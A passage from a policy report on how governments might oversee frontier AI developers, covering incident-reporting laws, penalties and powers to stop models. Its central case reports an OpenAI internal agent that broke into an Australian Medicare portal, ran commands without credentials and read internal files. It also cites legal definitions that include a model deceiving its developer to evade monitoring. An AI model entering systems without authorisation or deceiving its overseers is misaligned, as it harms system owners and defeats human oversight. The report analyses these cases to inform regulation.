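In this mixed regime, a new regulator would enforce the rules, and the Australian AI Safety Institute would assess the models. The government hasn't published a draft law and hasn't decided which companies the rules would cover, what an evaluation would involve or how large the penalties would be. It expects to give further details by the end of 2026 and introduce legislation in 2027.

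Australia's main leverage over foreign developers is access to its market. This leverage should work on a company that sells widely there, unless complying would cost more than the sales are worth. But an AI agent can break into an Australian computer from anywhere, and a developer with no customers or property in the country would have little reason to pay an Australian fine.

The government also hopes to persuade companies to train models in Australia, which it thinks would give it more access and influence. A parliamentary committee has since recommended that Australian agencies get early access to frontier models trained there. In its final report, which Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) summarises, the committee envisages evaluators embedded in AI companies, with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities.

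The committee suggests that companies that train elsewhere meet the same requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. A British or American evaluator could then do the work near the developer, and the company would not have to repeat the examination for every country. This is probably the only way for a country of Australia's size to learn much about how foreign companies train their models.

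If Australia relies on evaluations by the American and British institutes, the arrangement can be only as strong as those institutes. They have no legal power to make a developer cooperate, so a developer could refuse an evaluation abroad that would have been compulsory in Australia. American secrecy rules might also prevent evaluators from sharing their findings. Australia could accept foreign evaluations only if they covered specified risks and Australian officials could question the evaluators. Otherwise, the developer would have to give the Australian institute remote access to its model before offering it in Australia.

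New York faces a milder version of this problem. Its law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state, so companies based elsewhere aren't exempt, as the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains. The largest American developers have customers in New York and property that American courts can reach, but a foreign company that only publishes its weights online may have neither.

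Belfield proposes using access to advanced chips as leverage. Governments would let companies accumulate large numbers of chips only if they followed the rules, and countries without a certified system of regulation could not import them. A handful of companies control many steps in the production of these chips, so a few governments could enforce these limits. The system would take years to negotiate and would do nothing about chips that companies already have. Belfield also accepts that his proposals would make less sense if developers found ways to build frontier models with far less computing power. Australia could join such a system but could not create it alone.

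### The alternative of licensing developers now

A legislature could require developers to hold a licence before training a model above some threshold, instead of assembling substitutes for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe American nuclear regulation as the strict end of the range of regulatory models for AI. American nuclear plants need site-specific licences and undergo continuous inspection, and their operators need security clearances and intensive formal training. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on whether AI developers need the same.

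The best argument for a licence is that it checks a company's competence before the company has a dangerous model. Waiting until release could be too late, because the model may already have been stolen or used carelessly inside the company. The company would also have to show that it had enough staff and money, so officials would not first discover a shortage after an accident. A developer would fear a $1 million penalty much less than losing its permission to train models.

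#### Incumbents

Critics object that licences protect the companies that already have them. Large developers can afford lawyers and may help write criteria that match their own practices, while a newcomer has to wait for permission. Belfield replies that licensing would affect only the five to ten largest companies and their partners, because nobody else can afford a frontier training run. He argues that compliance would cost these companies a small fraction of what they spend on development.

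That answer depends on the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that computing becomes cheaper every year, so a threshold set at a fixed number of operations would gradually bring smaller firms under the rules. A threshold based on spending would reduce this problem.

The transition might favour incumbents more than the threshold does. A country licenses its first nuclear operators before they start their reactors, but the leading AI developers already have enormous numbers of users, and a government would hesitate to shut one down while it considered an application. It would probably give them all temporary licences, so only newcomers would have to pass a full examination before starting. Congress could limit this advantage by making existing developers pass the same examination within, say, two years.

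#### Open models

Licensing could also end the open release of frontier models. Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can run and change it. They can't monitor every user or recall the model after an accident, so a licence that required either would in effect ban open release. Open models benefit researchers, who can study them closely, and small firms, which can use them without depending on a few suppliers.

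A licence could omit those conditions, apply only to the developers of the largest models, and leave everyone free to download and modify the models they publish. Because nobody can reverse an open release, the regulator could ask for stronger evidence beforehand, including tests with the safeguards removed, and many open models would still meet that standard.

Even if a country required licences, people there could still download models from countries that did not. To prevent that, a government would have to control who may possess or use powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such controls would seriously threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. National licences would therefore restrict domestic developers of open models more than they would restrict the supply of those models.

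These objections are serious. Legislators could answer much of them through careful drafting, but drafting can't make up for a lack of expertise. A new office with a handful of technical staff could not reliably tell a competent developer from one that merely appeared competent. It would probably approve every large applicant, and the public would then believe that those developers had been properly assessed. If it did refuse a company, it might struggle to explain why, and the company would suspect favouritism, as happened when the American government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5. For now, a register with enforceable duties is the better choice, provided that the legislature builds the capacity that licensing would need.

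### What to build first

These parts take anywhere from months to years to build. New York completed its law in March 2026 and opened its register in November. Naming an accountable executive could be just as quick. Training a large group of evaluators will take the longest, so governments should start paying for it immediately. They should also start negotiating with foreign institutes early, since no country controls how long negotiations take.

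The first statute should include rights of access. They impose little burden until officials use them, and a legislature that leaves them out may not revisit the subject for years. New York passed a law without them and now needs a second one to add them. Minimum standards for competence can come later, after officials have inspected several companies and learned which shortages cause trouble. Security and basic governance are exceptions, because regulators already know enough to set a minimum for both.

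Belfield proposes a similar progression for permission to train and release models. At first, developers would notify the government of large training runs. Later they would submit risk assessments, and eventually they would need approval before starting. For release, they would first share their own test results, then give independent testers access, and finally need the regulator's authorisation. Each step would give officials practice with the information they need for the next.

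The danger is that a government will take the first step and stop. In New York, developers' summaries of internal risks for the first quarter of 2027 will be due by 30 April under current guidance. If DIGIT doesn't have enough experts by then, it may collect documents that nobody can assess. The yearly report that DIGIT must publish from January 2028 offers a chance to correct this. The report can recommend changes to the act, and the legislature could ask DIGIT to state each year whether it has the staff to judge a developer's competence. Once DIGIT has that staff and the remaining objections have acceptable answers, the state could turn registration into a licence by adding conditions to the statement that developers already file.

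| Condition | What can replace the licence | Law or plan that provides it | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage and a register | A compute or spending test, a power to designate other firms, and compulsory registration | RAISE Act (law), for large developers only | Officials learn of a developer from the news or after an incident |
| An accountable person or entity | A named executive who can stop a release, and liability for the parent company | EU Code of Practice (voluntary), in part | Nobody has clear authority to stop a dangerous test |
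| Competence and resources | Continuing duties on security, staffing and funds | Australia's plan, for security only | A developer can cut its safety staff and keep training |
| A capable regulator | Technical staff paid for by developers, with rights to inspect and test | EU AI Act (law) for access; RAISE Act (law) for funding | Officials have to rely on what developers tell them |
| Qualified evaluators | Public teams for sensitive tests, with supervised private auditors and university centres for the rest | New York's university centre (open); FRONTIER Act (bill) | Rights of access go unused, or reviews are late and shallow |
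| Reach over foreign firms | Conditions on market access, recognition of foreign evaluations, and controls on chips | EU AI Act and RAISE Act (laws) and Australia's plan, through market access | Developers can avoid the rules by staying abroad |

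## Incident reports, penalties and the power to stop a model

Once officials know which firms train frontier models, they still have to find out when a safeguard or test has failed. They can learn this from the firm, an employee, a victim or their own monitoring. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, nobody told the government for almost three months.

### The Medicare breach

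As part of a test, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, publishes statistics on this spending through an online portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of official emails and messages, reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

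The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

In Australian time, the main events were:

- **19 June:** The agent enters the portal. In California it is still 18 June.
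- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, which it found while reviewing past tests and training runs.
- **10 September, 2.42 am:** OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox that receives security tips from the public.
- **11 September, 2.12 pm:** Staff see the email during a daily check.
- **15 September:** Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline.
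- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

The documents show that OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, though it may have found it somewhat earlier. OpenAI gave notice 29 days after 12 August, which was 83 days after the breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* gives one day more because it counts from the American date.

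OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It later apologised and admitted it should have responded better, the Associated Press reported on Boston 25 News.

The government was slow as well. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said investigators would examine why its own systems had missed the breach (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and the prime minister's office first heard of it nine days after OpenAI's email. A reporting deadline achieves little if the warning goes to a mailbox that staff check once a day, so a government that imposes one should also staff a contact point at all hours.

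### What counts as an incident

California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define in almost the same words. The term covers:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
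- a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

The deception category requires no injury, but it excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

The Medicare breach probably fits none of these categories. Nobody was hurt, and the agent took no weights. It got around the portal's restrictions, but nothing in the public account suggests it deceived OpenAI. The exclusion for evaluations would not have applied, because the test was about medical spending rather than deception, but the other elements would still have been missing. California's SB 53 was already in force and covers OpenAI, but the company could plausibly say it had nothing to report under that law.

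The definition also has a gap for theft. If a spy copied the weights of even the most capable model, the developer would not have to report it under the weights category until somebody was injured.

One argument for a narrow definition is that agents constantly do small things their developers didn't intend, and officials who received a report of each one might overlook the important ones. Australia's plan, by contrast, is too broad. According to Boston 25 News, it would require rapid notice of incidents such as "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with a developer's intentions. Read literally, this could include an agent deleting the wrong draft of a letter.

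A better definition would add two events to the American list: a model entering or altering a computer system without the owner's agreement, and anyone copying a frontier model's weights without permission. It would cover the Medicare and Hugging Face breaches. It would also be easier to apply, because a company can usually tell from its logs whether a model entered a system, but has to estimate whether an event increased catastrophic risk.

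### Three deadlines applied to one breach

The table shows what each state would have required if the breach had counted as a critical safety incident and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August. It draws on AGORA's copy of SB 53, the amended RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
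|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law, in force since 1 January 2026 | Law, takes effect 1 January 2027 | Law, takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
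| Who receives ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline in the Medicare case | 27 August | 15 August | 15 August |
| Days from that deadline to OpenAI's email | 14 | 26 | 26 |

The Illinois act is the newest of the three. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and many of its duties start only in 2028, according to the National Law Review. But the section on incidents has no delayed start date, so it should apply from January.

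According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), New York's governor proposed California's 15-day deadline, and only for incidents that had definitely happened, but legislators insisted on 72 hours and a reasonable belief that one had occurred. The lower standard of certainty may matter more than the shorter deadline. A company that was still "validating and investigating the facts" could argue in California that it had not yet discovered an incident, but in New York it would have to report once the facts supported a reasonable belief. Early reports will contain mistakes, so all three states allow developers to amend them.

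However, none of these deadlines would have helped during the first 54 days, because each depends on what the developer knows. A developer that never reviewed its agents' logs might never have to report anything. Legislators could fix this by requiring developers to monitor their agents, as OpenAI urged California to do in August, and by counting the deadlines from when competent monitoring would have revealed the incident.

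The statutes also don't require developers to warn the victim. If OpenAI had reported to California on 27 August, Services Australia might still have heard nothing until September. California's law lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. Usually only a system's owner can fix the flaw and check whether anyone else has exploited it, so developers should tell the owner at least as soon as they tell the state.

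Publication can wait longer. On 16 September, OpenAI published its own policy on reporting misaligned behaviour, which puts cases that affect other organisations on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware. Some delay is sensible because criminals could exploit a flaw that the owner has not yet fixed. But secrecy can also spare a government embarrassment. The Australian documents show that an official planned to ask OpenAI to agree that nothing about the breach would be published "without mutual agreement". A law could allow secrecy until the owner has fixed the flaw and then require publication within a set period.

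All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, so the public may never see an individual report. The states promise yearly summaries of anonymised information instead. California's first is due in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Because there are so few large developers, officials may struggle to write a summary that is specific enough to be useful without revealing which company it concerns.

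### Employees who report and firms that admit failures

Employees may know about an incident before officials do. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to retaliate against "covered employees", whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people within the company. In Illinois, they may also report to the state's emergency management agency. Both states also require large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports every quarter with directors and officers, except any accused in a report.

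California gives employees stronger remedies. They can sue their employer, whereas only the Attorney General can seek penalties for other breaches of the law, as National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains. The employee must show that a protected report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. The Illinois act creates no private right to sue and has none of these rules on proof or legal fees, though it leaves the state's general Whistleblower Act in place.

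New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees there have to rely on the state's general labour law, which protects reports of illegal conduct and of substantial dangers to public health or safety. That law is wider in one respect, because it also covers people who don't work on AI risk.

The Medicare case shows how a narrow definition of an incident also weakens these protections. Suppose a member of OpenAI's security team had decided in late August that the company was taking too long to tell Australia. If the breach was not a critical safety incident, the delay did not violate SB 53's reporting rule. To be protected, the employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken another part of the act, such as the duty to follow its framework, or that the breach revealed a catastrophic danger. The act's new protections also don't mention reports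 to a foreign government, even though the Australian authorities were the ones who needed to know.

Companies that report their own failures get confidentiality, the right to correct a report, and an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but no promise of a lower penalty. In Illinois, the report goes directly to the Attorney General, who can sue over whatever it reveals. New York's AI office must consider forwarding reports to the state's Attorney General.

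Under these rules, a developer can pay less by staying silent about an incident than by reporting it. Suppose an incident shows that a developer broke its own framework, and the state always seeks the maximum penalty when it learns of a violation. In California, a developer that reports the incident pays $1 million. One that stays silent pays nothing if the state never finds out and $2 million if it does, half for the original breach and half for hiding it. Silence therefore costs less on average if the chance of discovery is below 50%. In New York and Illinois, a later violation can cost $3 million, so a silent developer could pay $4 million if discovered, and the break-even chance would be 25%.

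A lower penalty for prompt reports would change this. If a company that reported its own breach paid at most $100,000, one in California could expect to lose less by staying silent only if the chance of discovery were below 5%. Under a similar rule in American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, except in cases of crime or accidents. An AI law should likewise deny the lower penalty to companies that acted recklessly, or companies could take risks knowing that a report would limit the penalty.

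### Fines compared with revenue

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. New York's limits were $10 million and $30 million until the March 2026 amendment reduced them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

These penalties apply only to large developers, whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. For comparison, the table includes a hypothetical firm with yearly revenue of $20 billion, a realistic size for a leading developer.

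| Yearly revenue | $1 million penalty | $3 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 1 ÷ 500 = 0.2% | 3 ÷ 500 = 0.6% |
| $20 billion | 1 ÷ 20,000 = 0.005% | 3 ÷ 20,000 = 0.015% |

The larger firm takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. Even New York's original maximum penalties would have been only 0.05% and 0.15% of its annual revenue, while the European Union's maximum is 3%.

If the firm failed to report ten incidents and courts counted each failure separately, it could owe $10 million in California and $28 million each in New York and Illinois ($1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each of the other nine). The total of $66 million would be 0.33% of its yearly revenue.

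These fines alone probably don't deter a large developer. A firm with $20 billion in revenue takes in about $55 million a day. If its managers thought that reporting an incident created even a 2% chance of losing one day's sales, the expected loss of $1.1 million would exceed the maximum fine for a single failure to report.

Companies have other reasons to obey. A hidden breach could damage a firm's reputation, lose it government contracts or lead to a lawsuit like the one California's Attorney General brought over Hugging Face. The Medicare breach led to a public apology and plans for a new national regulator, which is far more serious for OpenAI than a $1 million fine. But a company that stays silent hopes to avoid these consequences too, since they follow only if somebody finds out.

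Under the three acts, every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones face a civil penalty for failing to do so. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could therefore ignore the deadline without risking a fine.

Penalties that rose with both revenue and delay would work better. For example, a daily fine of 0.01% of yearly revenue would be $2 million for the firm in the table and $50,000 for a firm at the state threshold. A delay of 26 days past New York's deadline, as in the Medicare case, would cost the larger firm $52 million. The scheme would also need a minimum daily fine for laboratories with almost no revenue.

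Australia is considering criminal penalties as well. Mayger (2026) reports in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that the government's review of the breach recommended punishing "egregious regulatory non-compliance" and creating an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. The government has accepted both recommendations but has not yet published a bill. The new offence would address a gap in hacking laws, which usually require a person who intended the unauthorised access. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended this breach, and it is unclear whether it broke any existing Australian law.

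### Three American proposals to stop a model

A fine comes after the event and does not stop the model. Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would let the federal government intervene directly.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to justify the order, and courts could review it. Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, has started rewriting the bill.

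The House "kill switch" bill, unveiled on 23 July 2026, would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. The power to restrict matters because officials could, for instance, cut off a model's internet access without taking the model away from every customer. But the bill's exemption for structured testing might have covered the Medicare agent, which was in an internal evaluation. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

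Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a third plan. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report whose sources were two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. Under the plan, developers of the most advanced models would have a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

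The senators had not published any text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. Thune, the majority leader, and Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, are Republicans. Democrats will control the Senate from January, so the plan's future depends on whether they take it up.

A duty of care would resemble the general duty that Hopkins considers essential to a safety case regime. But the Senate version would cover only catastrophic risks, so an incident like the Medicare breach would probably fall outside it. The plan would also override state AI laws, which could remove the reporting duties in California, New York and Illinois. Congress could avoid duplicate reports without overriding these laws, because all three states already let developers follow an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of their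 own. For this, Illinois also requires equivalent audits.

An order to stop a model might block its first release, cut off existing customers, or end its use inside the company. The Senate plan, as reported, concerns release, so it would not have affected the Medicare agent, which OpenAI was using internally. An order has little effect once the developer has published the model's weights. An emergency power should therefore cover training and internal use, and officials need to hear about incidents early enough to use that power.

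### Between a fine and a shutdown

For an incident like the Medicare breach, a $1 million fine would be too weak, and shutting down OpenAI's models would be excessive. The breach revealed a serious problem with how the company contained its agents, but not an imminent catastrophe. An American regulator with only these two powers would probably just impose the fine.

The FRONTIER Act has this gap because it doesn't clearly oblige a developer to correct a serious weakness until the danger is imminent. Fathom (2026), which supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix identified weaknesses early, instead of acting "only once a catastrophe is imminent".

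The most useful addition would be a power to order developers to fix a named weakness by a set date. British safety inspectors already have such a power. They can issue an *improvement notice*, which gives a company time to correct a breach of the law, or a *prohibition notice*, which can stop an activity immediately if it risks serious injury. A company can appeal against either. An appeal suspends an improvement notice until the tribunal decides, but a prohibition notice stays in force unless the tribunal orders otherwise, so people are normally still protected during the appeal.

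An AI statute could provide a similar series of steps:

| Step | How officials might have used it after the Medicare breach |
|---|---|
| Demand for records | OpenAI must hand over the agent's logs within two days |
| Order to fix a named weakness | Within 30 days, OpenAI must stop internal agents from breaking into outside systems and show that the fix works |
| Temporary restriction | Until then, agents without the usual safeguards may not connect to the internet |
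| Suspension | If OpenAI misses the deadline or another breach follows, it must stop using the agents concerned |

The order should state the required result and let the developer choose the method, because its engineers know the system better than officials do. The developer might repair only the fault that officials found, so the order could also require it to search for the same fault in its other models and tests. A private verifier or a government tester could check the results.

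Developers might reasonably worry that a regulator with such a power would end up managing their engineering if officials could order any improvement they liked. The worry is weaker if officials must first identify a specific incident, failed test or breach of the framework, and explain how the weakness it revealed could lead to serious harm.

### Political misuse and mistakes

An administration could use the power to stop models as a political weapon. It might suspend the model of a company that had criticised it, or be lenient with a company whose owners supported it. Even the threat of an order before an important launch could persuade a company to make concessions. The restriction of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June shows why companies take this risk seriously.

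Honest officials would make mistakes too. Suppose that 1 in 20 alarms about a model is real, and that officials recognise 90% of real emergencies but mistake 10% of false alarms for real ones. Out of 1,000 alarms, they would issue orders in 45 real emergencies and 95 false ones, so about two-thirds of the orders would be wrong. These figures are invented, but the same thing happens whenever real emergencies are rare. Mistaken orders could interrupt services that hospitals or software defenders depend on.

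Officials may suspend a harmless model by mistake, so the first order should be short, but they should still have the power to issue it. A mistaken three-day suspension is expensive, but far less so than a catastrophe on the scale these bills address. Officials can use the three days to gather better evidence, which should end most false alarms.

The existing proposals rely mainly on courts to prevent abuse. ARI's 72-hour emergency order would let officials act first and go to court afterwards. Anthropic's draft would make them ask a judge first, which guards best against abuse but could cause delays in a real emergency. Under the Senate plan, a company could challenge a decision to block its model, but that right would help little if the case took six months and the model stayed blocked throughout. The statute should set a deadline for the hearing and let the judge appoint independent technical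 experts. Those with clearance could examine classified evidence in private.

Courts would struggle most with selective enforcement, because an order against one company can be well founded even if officials ignored the same danger at a rival. Congress could require each order to cite a published standard, give reasons, and explain why the government had not acted against other models with similar test results. It could also require a career technical official to sign the factual findings and an inspector general to review every order afterwards. A secretary who wanted to punish a critic would then need the technical official to sign a false finding, and would have to expect the inspector general to read it.
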